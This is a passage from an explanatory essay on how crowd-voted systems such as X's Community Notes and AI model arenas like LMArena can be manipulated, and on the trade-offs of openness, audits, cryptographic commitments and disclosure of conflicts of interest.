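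Attackers can also block good notes. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated ratings from 10,750 people. When about 12% of them (roughly 1,300 people, a larger operation than most of the Turkish attacks) consistently marked down notes that deserved publication, the system published none of the helpful notes. Its filter for unreliable raters stopped working at about the same point, because it judged raters against a consensus that the bad raters had shifted. Smaller or less persistent groups that marked down notes indiscriminately did far less damage.

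Even when all raters were honest, the software left more than 40% of helpful notes unpublished in the main simulations. Truong and colleagues also cite figures showing that the real system published only 8.3% of the notes submitted to X between January 2021 and January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours.

### What a bridging leaderboard would measure

The same idea would fit the Bradley-Terry model with one extra term. For a voter comparing models A and B,

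log-odds of choosing A = strength of A − strength of B + voter's position × (position of A − position of B)

The arena would then rank models by strength alone. Suppose 80% of voters like detailed answers and choose A over B 70% of the time. The other 20% like brief answers and choose A 20% of the time. A wins 60% of the votes overall, but if the two groups are equally far from the midpoint, the formula predicts that a voter at the midpoint would choose A 43% of the time, so B ranks higher.

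That ranking would measure how well a model suits people with different tastes. It might help a company choose one assistant for all its staff. But it wouldn't show which model most people prefer, and it would penalise a model that a large group likes for good reasons. It also wouldn't correct for a taste that everyone shares, so if both groups like flattery, a flattering model would still score higher.

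This defence would help most if the attackers' votes formed the main division among voters, because the software could then attribute their support to a shared loyalty. But with only one line of positions, it might capture a taste for long answers instead and leave the loyal fans' votes in the strength term. The two-stage attack would also carry over, since false voters could first build voting histories that look like opposing tastes.

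The lack of voting history is a more basic obstacle. The simulated attackers on Community Notes each cast 100 ratings to establish their positions, and few arena visitors vote nearly that often. An arena would need logins and many more returning voters to build that history. Community Notes can also leave a note undecided, as it had done with 88% of notes in the January 2025 data, but a leaderboard that left most of its models unranked would be of little use.

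### Should an operator publish its rules?

X describes the main stages of its Trends system but not the scoring formula or the exact filters. For Community Notes, it publishes the code and the ratings, with a 48-hour delay on the data. A leaderboard has to choose between these approaches, and neither is obviously right.

Secrecy makes an arena's defences harder to evade. If an arena published the test it uses to flag voters, an attacker could calculate the effect of each vote beforehand and stay just below the threshold. If it also published which votes it had removed, the attacker could try several methods and keep using those whose votes weren't removed. Min and colleagues found that even the voting records help attackers.

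If a leaderboard's filtering rules are secret, outsiders can't reproduce its ranking, which makes the ranking hard to trust as a measurement. Suppose a model has won 5,000 of 10,000 battles against equally strong opponents. A filter that wrongly discards 200 of those wins lowers the model's score by 7 points, which was the gap between first and second place on Arena in November 2026. With secret rules, the operator could discard wins like this, by mistake or deliberately, without anyone noticing.

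Openness also helps outsiders find faults, such as the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. Selvam and colleagues needed X's code and data to discover their attack, and X then changed its algorithm. The same openness let attackers reconstruct every rater's position. But without the data, defenders outside the company can hardly look for weaknesses, while a determined attacker may still find one.

The case for openness seems stronger overall, provided the operator keeps a few replaceable secrets. Cryptographers have long followed a similar principle, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. For a fixed test, the key is the set of questions, so the organiser can publish the scoring code and rules, then publish the questions when it retires them. An arena has no such simple secret, because information about who its voters are is both private and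 useful to attackers, so it needs a compromise.

**Open code with private abuse filters** is the easiest defence to carry over. Arena has published its ranking code, logs changes to its method, and releases some of its votes. It says this lets anyone audit the leaderboard. But the released share is small. LMArena's *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* (2026) reports 50 million votes since the previous May and 145,000 published battles, about 0.3% of the vote count.

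Even if all 145,000 votes came from a single leaderboard with 400 models, each model would appear in only about 725 of them. Its score would then have a standard error of about 13 points, which is too large to check a 7-point lead. Outsiders can use the data to confirm that the code works, but not that the published ranks are right. They also can't tell what Arena's filters removed, or whether the sample is typical of the votes Arena kept.

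**Delayed release** would let the operator publish much more data. X's 48-hour delay would be too short for an arena, because most models' scores hardly change in two days. Selvam and colleagues also got around the delay on Community Notes by predicting a note's position from its text. A three-month delay would hide most of the votes on a newly launched model while its rank matters most, yet still allow a full check later. That check would come too late for anyone who had bet on the ranking or bought the model, but the risk of embarrassment could still deter companies from cheating.

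**An outside auditor** could see data the public can't, including network addresses and deleted votes. The auditor could recalculate the ranking with and without the filters and report how far each model moved. To measure recall, the auditor could plant 1,000 false votes in a copy of the data and count how many the filters catch. The auditor should publish reports at long, irregular intervals, because an attacker could use a monthly figure for each model to check whether last month's votes had worked. The auditor would also need to be independent of the operator, which is hard to arrange if the operator pays for the audit.

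**Cryptographic commitments** let someone prove later that they haven't changed a file. A hash function turns the file into a short code, and finding a different file with the same code is practically impossible. A leaderboard organiser can publish the code for a hidden test before any model takes it, then release the questions afterwards. Anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the organiser didn't swap questions after seeing the scores.

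*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) builds a whole leaderboard on this idea. The organiser commits to the test, and each developer commits to a fixed version of its model. Independent computers run the model, auditors score the answers without knowing whose they are, and a blockchain (a shared record that no single party can rewrite) stores the results permanently. Everyone involved puts down a deposit they can lose for misconduct.

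A commitment to the model could have exposed the mismatch over Llama 4 Maverick, because Meta published that model's files and anyone could have compared the codes. It would be much less useful for a model that stays on its owner's servers, where outsiders have no file to check. Running such a model on independent computers would require the owner to hand over a file worth billions of dollars. Those computers would also receive the test questions, which could leak from any of them.

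A commitment also doesn't show that the original data were trustworthy. It would preserve a false vote just as it would a true one, and it can't reveal whether a developer trained a model on the test before registering the model. *TRUST* proposes statistical checks for that kind of training but reports no trial of the leaderboard.

The deposits also create a problem, because in the proposal's general scheme auditors can lose money when they disagree with the consensus. That may be reasonable for checking a calculation, but if auditors are judging which answer people prefer, it would discourage honest minority opinions and encourage auditors to guess what the others will say.

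An arena could publish a hash of its complete vote log every day and give the log to an auditor later. The operator could still remove votes, but could not secretly change the record of which votes had arrived. This needs no blockchain, deposits or access to anyone's model.

### When the competitors pay the operator

Auditing matters more when the operator has a financial interest in the result. In 2010, Twitter began selling places on its trending list as "Promoted Trends", which it labelled as advertising so readers could tell which topics were paid for. A leaderboard company's financial interest in the developers it ranks is harder for readers to see.

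Arena began as a university project and now sells evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. In October 2026 it raised $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation, in a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). That brought its total funding to about $450 million. Lightspeed has also backed Anthropic, and Khosla has backed OpenAI, both of which Arena ranks.

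LMArena's customers include OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to a company press release (LMArena, 2026). Roof and Drew add Microsoft in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. Annualised revenue rose from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million by June 2026. The company's chief executive acknowledged that customers pay for what they use rather than subscribing, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

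There seems to be no public evidence that Arena has changed a rank to please a customer. LMArena's *AI Evaluations*, the announcement of the paid service, promises the same method for every model "with no preferential treatment". The company has a strong reason to keep that promise, since its evaluations would lose much of their value if people stopped trusting the leaderboard. Its largest customers also compete with one another, and each would object if Arena favoured a rival.

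That protection is weaker where the large customers want the same thing. They all benefit from testing many model variants in private, and small developers can rarely afford to build that many. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* describes charges based on the votes and prompts a customer uses. If Arena charges for private tests of variants, a cap like the limit of three at a time that Singh and colleagues proposed would reduce its revenue. *Investing in LMArena*, by the investment firm a16z, lists "maintaining neutrality under commercial pressure" among the company's challenges.

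Selling data also gives Arena a reason to publish less of it. Zhang reports in *LMArena*, a profile for the investment firm Contrary, that the company has committed to releasing up to 20% of its preference data and keeps the rest for commercial products. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the secrecy protects the ranking from attackers and how much protects the business.

Competing leaderboards can also have conflicts of interest. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reported that Scale AI launched a vote-based ranking called SEAL Showdown in September 2025. Meta had bought 49% of Scale that June. Fixed tests have similar conflicts. OpenAI produced SWE-bench Verified, Kelly and colleagues at Google produced *Humanity's First Exam*, and both companies' models compete on such tests.

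An operator could disclose its conflicts of interest without helping attackers. It could state beside each model's rank whether the developer is a customer of the operator or shares an investor with it, and how many variants the developer tested before release.
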